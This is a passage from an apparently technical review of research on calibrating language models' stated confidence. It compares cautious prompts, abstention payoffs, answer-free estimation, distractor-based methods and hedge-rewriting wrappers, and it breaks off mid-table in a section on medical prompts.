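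In the first version of *Calibrating LLM Confidence with Semantic Steering* (2025), Zhou, Jin and colleagues say researchers disagree about whether a prompt's wording affects a model's stated confidence. They cite *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), by Miao Xiong and colleagues, as arguing that prompts shift confidence only negligibly. In Zhou and Jin's experiments, telling a model to be very cautious lowered its confidence a great deal, while a milder note had almost no effect.

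Zhou and colleagues read the earlier paper too strongly, and the two papers disagree much less than the newer one suggests. Xiong and colleagues compared five prompting strategies on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that a suitable prompt can reduce ECE, but they found discrimination hard to improve. In one of their examples, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence every time. ECE was only 0.064, but because every answer had the same confidence, the scores could not be used to find the wrong ones. The five strategies mostly changed the procedure, for instance by asking for several candidate answers with a confidence for each. The claim about negligible shifts concerns a separate test in the earlier paper's appendix, and Zhou and colleagues say that test failed because it used only mild wording.

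Zhou and colleagues tested prompts on seven question sets. Every prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The "cautious" version added that the model was making important decisions and should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence. The "very cautious" version also told it to give low confidence on almost all answers, in the same words Miao and Ungar used to build their steering vector. Two confident versions mirrored these. The table shows how results for GPT-3.5 without step-by-step reasoning changed from the ordinary prompt, averaged here over the seven sets.

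| Added note | Mean confidence (points) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | −19.7 | −0.171 | +0.062 |
| Cautious | −0.8 | −0.010 | +0.020 |
| Confident | −1.1 | −0.008 | +0.003 |
| Very confident | +1.9 | +0.023 | +0.006 |

Strong wording changes the model's confidence scores. But the only instruction with a large effect tells the model to give low scores, so the drop reflects following the instruction more than self-assessment. Subtracting 20 points from every percentage would have a similar effect without a prompt.

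The 0.062 gain in AUROC is the part that subtraction can't explain, and it varied widely across the seven sets. On five of them the change was between −0.015 and +0.037. On business ethics it was +0.116, and on a task of counting objects in a list it was +0.286. The ordinary prompt's AUROC on the counting task was 0.503, almost exactly chance. Pushing the model away from the top of the scale seems to have revealed differences that the ceiling had hidden. Cacioli's point that rescaling cannot restore distinctions a model never expressed still holds, but here a prompt got the model to express some of them.

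Asking for confidence before the answer instead of after it did nearly as well, without any mention of caution. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, average confidence fell by about 18 points across the seven sets, ECE fell by 0.071 and AUROC rose by 0.048. A rating given first probably reflects how hard the question looks.

### Combining five levels of caution

Zhou and colleagues don't recommend the very cautious prompt by itself. Their method, SteerConf, puts each question to the model five times, once with each note and once with the ordinary prompt, and combines the results. It starts from the mean of the five stated confidences, *μ*, and multiplies this by two measures of consistency. One is the share of the five answers that agree with the most common answer, *κ*<sub>ans</sub>. The other is high when the five confidences are close together relative to their mean, where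 *σ* is their standard deviation:

$$\kappa_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

The final confidence is the product:

$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \kappa_{\text{conf}}$$

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia under four prompts and Sydney under the fifth, with confidences of 50, 80, 85, 90 and 95%. Four of the five answers agree, so *κ*<sub>ans</sub> is 0.8. The mean confidence is 80% and the standard deviation is 15.8 points, so *κ*<sub>conf</sub> is 0.835. The final confidence is 80 × 0.8 × 0.835, or about 53%. SteerConf then finds where this value falls between the lowest and highest stated confidences and returns the answer from the prompt at the matching level of caution.

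Zhou and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. They also ran every comparison with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The averages over the seven sets were:

| Model | Chain of thought | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, SteerConf | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, SteerConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.536 | 0.682 |
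| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.298 | 0.127 | 0.562 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 0.380 | 0.246 | 0.511 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.581 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0.233 | 0.162 | 0.582 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.107 | 0.072 | 0.655 | 0.811 |

ECE and AUROC both improve in every row, so the full method does more than make the model more cautious across the board. For GPT-3.5 without chain of thought, the very cautious prompt alone accounts for about 17 of the 21 points by which ECE falls, but only 6 of the 15 points by which AUROC rises. The rest of the AUROC gain comes from a structural intervention, which is to ask each question five times and check whether the answers agree.

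A comparison with ordinary repetition supports this. On five of the question sets, GPT-3.5 with chain of thought had an AUROC of 0.564 when it answered once. Asking it the same question five times in the same words, and using agreement between the answers as the confidence, raised the AUROC to 0.730. SteerConf reached 0.754. Its advantage over repetition was larger in ECE, where it scored 0.117 and repetition scored 0.187. Varying the caution seems to help mostly with average confidence, which SteerConf's formula also affects.

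That comparison is rough because the figures for the other methods are identical to those Xiong and colleagues published in 2023, while Zhou and colleagues ran their own tests between August 2024 and February 2025. This probably explains why their paper gives the same baseline, GPT-3.5 with chain of thought, an ECE of 0.203 on the school mathematics problems in one table and 0.101, the 2023 figure, in another. The appendix also prints identical text for the cautious and very cautious prompts in the chain-of-thought setting. If this isn't a copying error, the method used four different prompts there instead of five.

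Neither consistency term in the formula can exceed 1, so the final confidence can also never be higher than the mean of the five confidence scores. This suits a badly overconfident model but can worsen the calibration of one that is already close to calibrated. On business ethics, GPT-4 without chain of thought started with an ECE of only 0.051, and SteerConf raised it to 0.099 while AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.776. Llama 3's ECE on the same set rose from 0.150 to 0.265. All three models are several generations old, and a newer model may need less correction or respond to it differently.

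### Asking a model to hedge when it is unsure

A more natural instruction lets the model decide where to be cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared a plain question with one that also told the model to hedge when it was uncertain. To score the hedges, they trained a small language model on online workers' ratings to predict how confident a sentence sounds to people. Their hardest test was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that strong models often get wrong.

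| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 | 0.196 | 0.616 | 0.818 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.545 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.614 | 0.326 | 0.694 | 0.797 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.484 | 0.342 | 0.759 | 0.808 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.578 | 0.431 | 0.497 | 0.573 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.663 | 0.630 | 0.474 | 0.562 |
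| GPT-5 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.504 | 0.528 |

ECE fell and AUROC rose for all eleven models tested on SimpleQA, including four not shown here. This is better evidence for defenders of cautious instructions than the results from the very cautious prompt, because the instruction didn't ask for a particular level of confidence. But the size of the effect varied widely, with AUROC rising by 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 0.02 for GPT-5.

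GPT-5 did poorly when its hedges were scored, but its AUROC was 0.723 when Tao and colleagues asked it for a percentage instead, which suggests that it had some information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.818 for its hedges and 0.492 for its percentages, slightly worse than chance. A developer who tested only one of these methods could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

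Tao and colleagues' treatment of abstentions may also have inflated the gains in AUROC. They left abstentions out of ECE but counted them in AUROC as answers with zero confidence. An "I don't know" contains no right answer, so it presumably counts as incorrect, and a model can then raise its AUROC by abstaining at random. For example, the constructed model gets six of ten questions right, with 90% confidence in every answer. Suppose it abstains at random on five questions, three that it would have got right and two that it would have got wrong. That leaves three right answers and two wrong ones at 90% confidence, plus five abstentions at zero. AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.86, although the model's confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers when it does answer.

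The results still have some value, because abstaining is often the best response to an obscure question, and Tao and colleagues' models may well have abstained on the right ones. But their figures can't be used to separate better hedging from more frequent abstention. That would require knowing what the models would have answered when they abstained.

### Matching words to the model's own confidence

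Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, have a different goal, which they call faithful calibration: a model's words should match its internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, its internal confidence by their measure is 100%, and the faithful answer is an unhedged "Sydney".

They estimated internal confidence from 20 further answers to each question, as in Liu and Cohan's later study, and had another model rate how decisive the original wording was, from 0 to 1. With decisiveness *d<sub>n</sub>* and internal confidence *c<sub>n</sub>* for each of the *N* claims in an answer, the answer's faithfulness is

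$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lvert d_n - c_n \rvert$$

They then averaged this so that every level of internal confidence counted equally. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its internal confidence. When not asked to express uncertainty, twelve representative models averaged between 0.38 and 0.52 over ten question sets. Choosing the best of several simple requests for each set raised the range to 0.52–0.64, and no single wording was best for all models.

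Their own prompts draw on metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. One kind asks the model to write down reflections on its certainty before it answers. Another describes the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty, and a third adds examples of hedges to that description. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 versions of each kind, to check that the results didn't depend on a particular phrasing. The third kind did best in early tests. Used as a standing instruction, it raised faithfulness by up to 0.30 over no request and by up to 0.24 over a basic request. Accuracy was about the same as with the basic request. Without the metacognitive part, the prompts no longer gave consistent gains.

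These are large improvements, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 could come from hedging every claim equally. Suppose a model worded every claim at a decisiveness of 0.5 while its confidence was spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average gap between the two would be 0.25, so the model would score 0.75. That is well above any of the averages for simple requests and probably close to the best that the metacognitive prompts achieved. Liu and Cohan later found that a prompt of this kind made hedges harder to tell apart by internal confidence, which is consistent with uniform hedging. The MetaFaith study doesn't show whether the hedging was uniform or selective, and some of the gain may well come from selective hedging.

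Even a fully selective gain in faithfulness might not improve calibration, because a model that faithfully expresses misplaced confidence will still mislead its readers. Liu, Yona and colleagues compared their faithfulness measure with ECE and the Brier score, both computed from internal confidence and accuracy, and found correlations below 0.25 in most settings.

### Stating what a wrong answer costs

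"When uncertain" is vague, because it doesn't tell the model how uncertain it has to be. A prompt can make this exact by announcing a score for each outcome. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, for some threshold *t* between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

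This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Caution now means withholding only the answers whose chance of being right is below the threshold, provided that the model has a usable estimate of *p* and acts on it.

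Other payoffs can set the same threshold. If a right answer earns *α*, a wrong one loses *β* and abstaining earns *γ*, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

A scheme that awards 1 point for a correct answer, deducts 1 for a wrong answer and gives 0.5 for abstaining also has a confidence threshold of 0.75. For a perfectly rational test-taker, it is equivalent to the scheme with the 3-point penalty.

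*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such payoffs. Its prompt, also called I-CALM, asks for a confidence with each answer, announces payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five norms about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. Under these payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 0.7. The model never receives any points, so the payoffs influence it only as text in the prompt.

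Zong and colleagues also checked whether each abstention had avoided an error or withheld a right answer. Whenever a model abstained, they asked it again and required a best guess. They tested three models on PopQA, a question set that includes many little-known facts. The counts below, per 1,000 questions, are calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Plain prompt: right / wrong answers given | I-CALM: right / wrong answers given | I-CALM: right / wrong answers withheld |
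|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 453 / 517 | 364 / 200 | 86 / 350 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 555 / 444 | 479 / 227 | 66 / 228 |
| Llama 3 8B | 305 / 658 | 217 / 230 | 53 / 500 |

With the prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, so its abstentions were clearly selective. Zong and colleagues use the difference, 0.44, as their measure of the quality of abstention. Abstaining without regard to correctness would score 0. A score of 0.44 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.72 if answering counts as high confidence and abstaining as low.

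Each element of the prompt improved the quality of abstention. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and quality fell to 0.33. Without the norms, quality fell to 0.38. When the prompt no longer asked for a confidence, the model answered only 25% of the questions and quality fell to 0.30, so having to state a confidence seems to have kept it from abstaining too readily. The full prompt gave the highest quality in 14 of 15 further combinations of model and question set. The norms are the element closest to a request about tone, and adding them improved the model's choice of which questions to answer even though the payoffs stayed the same.

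A simpler method sometimes did better, though. Zong and colleagues also ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and withheld the lowest-ranked ones until the same share of questions remained as with I-CALM. For GPT-5 mini, this method scored 0.48 and I-CALM scored 0.44, although I-CALM's stated confidences were better calibrated. I-CALM's headline improvement of 28.7% over this method is an average of −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama, so it comes largely from Llama, the oldest and smallest of the three models.

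The models also answered more often than the payoffs justified. Under the announced scoring rules, GPT-5 mini's responses to 1,000 questions would earn 364 − 200 + 0.4 × 436, or about 338 points, a large improvement on the roughly −52 they would have earned under the plain prompt. But a model that abstained on every question would earn 400, more than any of the three achieved. With a threshold of 0.7, the answers a model chooses to give should be right more than 70% of the time, but these models were right between 49% and 68% of the time when they answered.

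Extreme payoffs show even more clearly that models don't calculate a threshold. In a further test on GPT-5 mini, apparently without the norms, the model withheld 48% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones under the standard payoffs. When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100, it should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but it withheld almost the same shares, 47% and 9%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 made answering irrational at any confidence. The model then withheld more, but it still gave about two thirds of its right answers.

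This matters for the scheme with a threshold of *t*, which gives no points for abstaining and relies on the penalty alone. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had much more influence than the penalty, and they cite earlier work in which models often failed to adjust to large changes in the penalty. A developer who wants a threshold of 0.75 might do better to announce half a point for abstaining than a 3-point penalty, even though the two are mathematically equivalent. The developer would still have to measure the resulting threshold, because the model may not apply the stated one.

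### When a request for caution changes the answers

Cautious instructions can also make models answer fewer questions, which isn't always an improvement. In the MetaFaith study, models declined about 1% of questions under the plain prompt and about 7% when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. Accuracy fell because they had answered some of those questions correctly before. With the metacognitive prompts, the rate dropped to about 2% because the models hedged their answers instead of withholding them, which is usually better for the reader when the answer is right.

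Permission to abstain can have much stronger effects. Zong and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions and GPT-5 mini answered 29%. Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%, which makes the prompt useless for that model. With differences this large, a wrapper's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

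Their forced guesses also show whether I-CALM changed what the models would answer if they had to. With guesses included, GPT-5 mini answered about 46% of questions correctly under the plain prompt and 45% under I-CALM. Gemini went from 56% to 54%. Llama 3 8B fell from 31% to 27%, which is more than the study's margins of error of about one point would explain. Asking Llama only for a confidence left it at 30%, so most of the drop seems to come from the payoffs, the norms or the pressure to guess after abstaining. In Ahmed and colleagues' small experiment, by contrast, accuracy was higher when the prompt praised caution. A developer who adds a cautious instruction should therefore measure accuracy again along with confidence, including on questions where the model abstained.

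## The case for changing the task instead of the tone

Some researchers leave the tone alone and change what the model does before it rates an answer. Usually a model gives an answer and then its confidence in it. These researchers think that order encourages overconfidence, because the model is rating words it has just written and has no alternative to compare them with. A developer could instead present the answer as someone else's, ask for the confidence before any answer exists, or have the model rate competing answers too.

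As with cautious instructions, the best evidence for this view would be a rise in AUROC. But several of the main studies report only ECE, or ECE and the Brier score, so readers have to infer any effect on discrimination.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

Chatbots use a chat template, a fixed layout that divides a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) began by testing whether overconfidence comes from this template or from instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They took six open-weight models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and ran each as a base model, as a tuned model without the template, and as a tuned model with it. The models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects,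 and the researchers measured confidence from the token probabilities of the four option letters. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it. Instruction tuning therefore accounted for most of the increase in ECE, and the template for about a sixth.

They then used the template to change who seems to have given the answer. They placed each of the four options in the conversation, once as the assistant's reply and once inside the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence as the token probability of "true", as a percentage, and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table gives averages over the six models.

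| Form of confidence | Extra confidence in own answer (points) | ECE, own / user's answer | Brier, own / user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 0.288 / 0.190 | 0.297 / 0.208 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 0.608 / 0.429 | 0.547 / 0.352 |
| Seven-step scale | 26.8 | 0.501 / 0.240 | 0.433 / 0.181 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Their headline figure of up to 26% higher confidence is the average increase on the seven-step scale, in percentage points. For Qwen3 30B, the increase reached 46 points. The direction is surprising because models also tend to agree with the user (sycophancy), which would have raised their confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model implicitly treats having produced an answer as evidence that it is correct.

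A developer can improve calibration by sending the finished answer back in a user message and asking the model to rate it there. This requires one short extra query per answer and no retraining. It also reduced ECE on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU without answer options, with average reductions ranging from 0.063 to 0.181. In GPT-5.2, the reductions were 0.077 to 0.113.

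Most of the improvement seems to come from lower average confidence. For percentages, reframing lowered confidence by 18.1 points and ECE by 0.179. Subtracting 18 points from every rating would do the same to a model that is overconfident throughout. If we treat each model's ECE as its average overconfidence, a uniform cut would also explain nearly all of the improvement in Brier score for percentages, and about three quarters of it for the other two forms. The remaining quarter could reflect better discrimination. But only one option in four is correct, so a model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. After reframing, only the seven-step scale had a better average Brier score than that, and it was only slightly better. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also saw no clear difference between the confidence given to right and wrong answers.

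Scoring all four options also makes lower confidence look better than it would in ordinary use. Three quarters of the rated answers were wrong, whereas a user normally sees only the answer the model chose, which was right 58–83% of the time on this test. The tests with a single answer are closer to ordinary use, and most of their gains were smaller. The two prompts also differ in that one asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so either the position of the answer or the word "your" could be responsible for the bias.

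### Asking for confidence before the answer

Answer-free confidence estimation asks a model for its confidence before it answers, so that it has no answer of its own to favour. Xu and colleagues developed the method alongside their persona experiment. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, from 0 to 10. In a separate prompt, they asked it to answer the same questions with only the option letters. An estimate of 7 counts as 70% confidence across the ten questions.

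They tested three models on physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. One of their comparison methods also used groups of ten questions, but had the model answer them and estimate its score in the same prompt. This is the most useful comparison because both methods produce one estimate per ten questions and differ mainly in whether the model also answers the questions while estimating its score. The averages below are calculated from the nine subject-level results.

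| Average ECE | Confidence with each answer | Estimate while answering ten | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |

Separating the two tasks lowered ECE for every model, and the reduction was large for Claude. The paper reports a 58.4% reduction from the ordinary prompt for GPT-4o, but its subject-level results give that figure for Claude and 43% for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging the chances of being correct, though they say the mechanism remains unclear.

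The method also reduced overconfidence on questions without answer options, but it made GPT-4o underconfident. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, the model's average confidence was 78% when it estimated while answering and 25% when it estimated without answering, and it got 36% right both times. The paper reports an ECE of 0.06 for the answer-free estimate, but it must have been at least 0.11 because average confidence was 11 points below accuracy. An ECE of 0.11 would still be far better than the 0.42 for estimating while answering.

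The answer-free method doesn't help a reader decide which of the ten answers to check, because all ten share one confidence estimate and AUROC within a group is therefore 0.5. The estimates could still distinguish hard groups from easy ones, and Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's did so better than before. Llama's and Claude's estimates stayed fairly flat, so those two models mostly became less confident at every difficulty level. Groups of five gave similar results to groups of ten. For single questions, the closest evidence is Zhou and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5, in which asking for confidence before the answer raised AUROC slightly. The answer-free method takes very little compute, since it adds one query per ten questions and outputs a single number.

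### Showing the model wrong options

People become less overconfident when they have to consider why they might be wrong. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested whether something similar works for language models by adding distractors, or plausible wrong answers, to the prompt. GPT-4o mini wrote three distractors for each question in three question sets. Nine models then answered the questions, first without options and then by choosing from a shuffled list of the right answer and the three distractors.

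| SimpleQA | Accuracy, without / with options | ECE, without / with options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% / 73.4% | 0.450 / 0.037 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% / 47.4% | 0.750 / 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% / 44.0% | 0.810 / 0.361 |

These are large reductions in ECE, but they are little evidence of whether considering alternatives makes a model less confident. The prompt guaranteed that the list contained the right answer, so the model only had to recognise it instead of recalling it. Guessing alone would get 25% right. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 38 points, while its average confidence seems to have fallen only from about 80% to between 70% and 77%, judging from its accuracy and ECE. ECE therefore fell mostly because accuracy rose towards the model's existing confidence. Chhikara doesn't report AUROC, so the effect on discrimination is unknown.

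The method's main practical problem is that a developer who could put the right answer on every list wouldn't need the model. A search system could supply the options instead, but this would require running a search and using a longer prompt, and the right answer might be missing. If it is missing, forcing a choice could make things worse, because almost no model declined to answer when given options. Without options, Gemma 2 9B had left 33% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered.

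### Using the model's own alternatives

A model can also supply the alternatives itself. Two methods from 2023 do this, and later work uses both as baselines. Katherine Tian and colleagues introduced top-K prompting, in which the model answers a single query with its K best guesses and a probability for each. Sampling agreement, which Xiong and colleagues tested and SteerConf builds on, measures confidence by the share of repeated answers that match, so each additional run takes more compute.

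Top-K prompting has had mixed results since. In science tests by Xu and colleagues, it cut average ECE from 0.332 to 0.163 for Claude 3 Sonnet but only from 0.232 to 0.217 for GPT-4o. Sampling did worse than the ordinary prompt for all three models tested, but this result may be misleading. The study used only three samples and reports a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all random variation. If that setting was also used for the repeated answers, they would have agreed almost every time, whether right or wrong.

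In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) offer an explanation for top-K's weakness. A model that writes all its guesses in one reply can make the percentages add up to 100 even if it has no basis for them. They therefore have the model rate each candidate in a separate query. A model that has little knowledge of a topic tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains, which they call suggestibility. Separate ratings expose this because incompatible claims can all receive high confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw the same incoherence in their models' confidences for four mutually exclusive options, which added up to 198–315% on average for the model's own answers and 135–243% for the user's.

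Wang and Stengel-Eskin turn the excess into a correction called Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO). Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the confidence in the model's answer and *s<sub>i</sub>* the confidence in distractor *i*. The corrected value is

$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s_0}{\max\left(1,\; s_0 + \sum_i w_i s_i\right)}$$

A small auxiliary model calculates the weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, which is low for a distractor that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the answer. The maximum keeps the formula from raising confidence when the total is below 100%. DINCO then averages the resulting confidence with sampling agreement. Suppose a model rates "Sydney" at 90%, "Canberra" at 70% and "Melbourne" at 40% when asked about each separately. The total is 200%, so its confidence in "Sydney" drops to 45%. If three of five repeated answers say "Sydney", the agreement is 60% and the final confidence is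 52.5%.

To test the idea behind the correction, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The total confidence tended to be higher when the model had answered wrongly, so it helps indicate whether an answer is correct. They then compared DINCO with earlier methods, using about ten queries per question where the method allowed it. The table shows results on TriviaQA for Qwen3-8B and on the harder SimpleQA for the other two models.

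| ECE / AUROC | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.409 / 0.617 |
| Top-K prompting | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.535 / 0.566 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| DINCO, text only | not tested | 0.161 / 0.605 | 0.079 / 0.697 |
| DINCO, with token probabilities | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

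With access to token probabilities, DINCO had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the two 2023 methods, so this is the clearest case in which comparing alternatives improves discrimination. The text-only version also had lower ECE than the older methods for both models, but its AUROC for GPT-4.1 was 0.605, lower than that of every other method in the table. Dividing by the total made the average confidence more realistic but did not help identify the wrong answers. Developers would get this version if they use a model through an interface that returns only text.

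The gain in discrimination also depends on the task. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin scored individual claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B, DINCO reduced ECE from 0.162 to 0.076 compared with sampling agreement, while AUROC stayed about the same (0.771 and 0.767).

*CaliDist* (2026), a later method, presents a model with distractors (assertions, probing questions or corrupted samples) and estimates its confidence from how robust its behaviour is to them. The method can use token probabilities or stated confidence.

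### Choosing hedges from a confidence estimate

The methods so far produce a number, but many products show users only text. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an output wrapper that turns such a number into a suitable hedge. Unlike a fixed disclaimer, the hedge depends on the estimate for each answer, so it can help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

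It first collects 20 answers to a question, groups them by meaning and takes one from the largest group. The size of that group relative to the others provides the confidence estimate *μ*. A correction fitted on questions with known answers then maps this to a calibrated value *μ′*:

$$\mu' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \,\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} \,+\, b)}}$$

Here *w* and *b* are the two fitted numbers. The wrapper then picks from a prepared list the five hedges that best match *μ′* and gives them to a language model, which rewrites the answer. To build the list, Yeh and colleagues had three small language models rate how confident each hedge sounds in up to 20 sentences about unverifiable matters, such as "The neighbour is home".

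They tested the wrapper on answers from five open-weight models. For each question set, they fitted the correction on 30% of the questions, tested it on the rest, and also applied it to the other sets. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The table shows the average reduction in ECE, measured from how confident the wording sounded before and after the rewrite.

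| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The wrapper also had lower ECE than a prompt that told the model to hedge when uncertain. When the rewriting model was given the calibrated estimate but no list of hedges, the rewritten answers followed the estimate much less closely, so the list helps the model express the estimate in the text.

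How much the hedges help a reader sort right answers from wrong ones depends entirely on the estimate. As long as *w* is positive, the correction leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it can't improve discrimination. If the estimate carried no information, the fit would set *w* to about zero and produce blanket caution. The ECE reductions in the table don't show how well the hedges separate right from wrong, and the study reports no AUROC. Yeh and colleagues also tried an estimate based only on how confident the original answer sounded, and this still cut ECE by 38–43% when they fitted and tested on the same question set. Plain answers probably vary little in tone, so much of that reduction may have come from correcting the average.

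Agreement between repeated answers is a more promising basis. It had an AUROC of about 0.75 in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests on GPT-4.1 and Gemini. In Yeh and colleagues' study, it gave the largest ECE reductions of the three estimates they tried. The hedges also followed the estimate closely, so they probably conveyed some information about which answers were doubtful.

The evaluation is partly circular, however, because the three language models that rated the hedges for the list also judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. Their ratings correlated at 0.85 with human ratings on a separate benchmark, which makes this less worrying, but no human readers judged the rewritten answers. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each answer requires 20 generations, a grouping step and a rewrite, and the correction requires questions with known answers.

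### Extra queries, easy questions and cautious wording

One objection to structural methods is that a signal that needs no extra queries is sometimes just as good. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's comparison, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer had an AUROC of 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, slightly higher than DINCO's 0.786 and 0.762. Its ECE for GPT-4.1 was much worse (0.263 against 0.089), but a developer with some labelled questions could correct its average confidence afterwards. This probability works less well as a signal for long answers, because there are many ways to word the same claim and each has a low probability.

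When extra queries help, the choice of queries matters more than their number. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, DINCO used 32% more computation than ten-sample agreement. Using 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO and still didn't match its calibration. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also generated and rated the distractors in one step, which reduced the extra computation to 10% with similar results.

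A second objection is that methods that improve calibration on hard questions can worsen it on easy ones. Llama 3 70B answered 90% of the college biology questions correctly and was almost perfectly calibrated under the ordinary prompt, with an ECE of 0.014. Answer-free estimation made the model underconfident and raised its ECE to 0.171. Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE on the same subject rose from 0.042 to 0.171. Adding options to the easier TriviaQA questions raised GPT-4 Turbo's ECE from 0.025 to 0.048, even though its accuracy improved by five points. A developer who doesn't know how hard users' questions will be can't assume that either method will help.

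Structural prompts can also contain cautious wording, which makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement. Chhikara's prompts included an instruction to give a lower confidence score when uncertain, both with and without the options. The instruction therefore can't explain the difference between the two conditions, but the options might work differently without it. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.450 on SimpleQA when there were no options. The evidence from answer-free estimation avoids this problem because the model is asked only for a count of expected correct answers, with no instruction to be careful.

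## Whether a wrapper works through its format or its instructions

Many wrappers combine headings for the model to fill in with an instruction to hold back when the evidence is weak. If such a wrapper makes answers less overconfident, either part could be responsible. Testing the same headings with different instructions can separate their effects. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) did this with medical questions, many of which lacked information needed for a safe answer.

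### Four prompts for the same medical cases

The standard prompt asked the model to answer a clinical question "as accurately and safely as possible". The other three prompts required the same four headings: evidence present, evidence missing, sufficiency judgment, and answer. The table shows how their instructions differed and how often a model judge found unsafe overconfidence with each of the four prompts on the same cases.

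| Prompt | Four headings | Instruction | Unsafe overconfidence |
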